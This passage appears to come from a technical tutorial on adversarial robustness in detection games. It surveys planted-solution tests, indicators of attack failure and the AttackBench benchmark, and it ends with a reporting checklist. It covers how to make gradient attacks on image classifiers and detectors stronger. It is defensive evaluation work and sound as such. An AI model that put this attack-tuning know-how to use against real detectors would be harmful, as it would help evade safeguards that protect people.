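Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences and required a success rate of 95%. Eleven of the evaluations failed. For one defence, the attack found a planted solution only 4% of the time, and the evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing PGD from 20 steps to 75 raised the success rate on the test to 100% and cut the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. For another defence, the attack had ignored the detector. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector reduced accuracy from 99%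 to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked but the researchers had given it the wrong labels, a mistake the test cannot detect. In the other, the test was too easy, since random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack passes, then checking that random guessing does much worse.

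Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because it shows that an attack can find some way past the detector, while the attacker in a detection game wants the most profitable way. A game analyst could adapt the test by planting an action with a known high payoff.

### Checking how the attack ran

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for signs of trouble in the attack's own run. They use six checks:

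| Sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it | Use a smooth approximation |
| The loss varies by at least 10% on average within a tiny distance | Average the loss over random noise |
| The attack passed through a successful point but returned a failed one | Keep the best point |
| At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
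| The attack fools a substitute but not the real system | Attack the complete system |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the objective |

The third problem affected the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries. Correcting such problems greatly changed the results for several defences. One defence had been tested with only ten PGD steps, and its accuracy fell from 48% to 0% with 100. The accuracy of another, which rejects suspicious inputs, fell from 75% to 3% after the researchers let the attack run longer and stopped it from getting stuck in the rejection class. Each test used 100 inputs, which is enough to establish differences this large.

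Pintor and colleagues then ran two versions of APGD on six other published defences. In every case, the attack failed on at least two of ten inputs when it could change them without limit, even though a successful change must then exist. They conclude these evaluations are unreliable. They did not repair the attacks, so the results don't show how much lower the defences' accuracy would be under repaired attacks.

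They also warn that a run with no warning signs does not prove robustness. For example, small-step PGD on detector A, started at x = 1 with shrinking steps, has a usable gradient and a stable payoff, and it moves smoothly toward x = 2, where it escapes inspection every time. None of the six checks would raise a warning, yet the attack gap is 3.6.

### Comparing attacks with the best of many

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) take a third approach in *AttackBench*, which compares each attack with the combined results of all the others. For every input, the benchmark records the smallest successful change that any attack found. It then plots a network's accuracy against the size of the allowed change, once for the attack being scored and once for these best results. If S is the area under the first curve, S\* is the area under the second, and M is the area if no attack ever succeeded, the attack's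 optimality is

(M − S) / (M − S\*).

All three areas are measured up to the size of change at which the best results reduce accuracy to zero. Suppose the smallest known changes for two inputs are 1 and 2, and an attack needs changes of 1.5 and 2. Then M = 2, S\* = 1.5 and S = 1.75, so the attack's optimality is 50%.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, allowing at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per input. On CIFAR10, with a limit on the change to each pixel value, a version of APGD scored 97.6%, while the weakest implementation of FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% in any category, so combining several was always better than using one.

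The choice of software could matter more than the choice of algorithm. When the sum of all changes to an image was limited, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR10, but the version in a popular library scored about 26%. The library used five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the budget before the attack could look for smaller changes. Restarts help when they add to the total number of steps, but under a fixed budget they leave fewer steps for each run.

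Optimality measures how close an attack comes to the best attack found, not to the true best response. If every attack in the collection misses the same weakness, the best of them can still score close to 100%. The benchmark also covers only image classifiers. For a detection game, an analyst could build a similar collection of attacks and compare each one's payoff with the highest payoff any of them achieves.

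### What a game analysis should report

Standards for reporting attacks have existed for years. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a checklist of common errors, but Pintor and colleagues found that researchers had mostly neglected such guidelines because they are hard to apply. A game analysis can start with a short list of facts about the detector it recommends. For detector A, the entries might be:

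| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Any upload from 0 to 10 |
| Attack | PGD on the true payoff, shrinking steps, best point kept |
| Budget | 100 steps per start, 1,000 gradients in total |
| Restarts | 10 random starts, 6 of which reached the best result |
| Highest payoff found | 5.6, at x = 8 |
| Upper bound | 6.3, by branch and bound with five pieces |
| Largest possible attack gap | 0.7 |
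| Attack not used in training | Grid of 1,001 uploads, highest payoff 5.6 |

If there is no upper bound, the report should say so and give the results of a planted-solution test instead. It should not present the highest payoff found as the value of the game.

Training favours detectors on which the training attack does badly, so the last item should be an attack that searches differently, for example without gradients or with a different objective. If this attack finds a higher payoff, the defender may want to retrain against it. After retraining, it is no longer an independent check, so the new detector needs to be tested with another attack.
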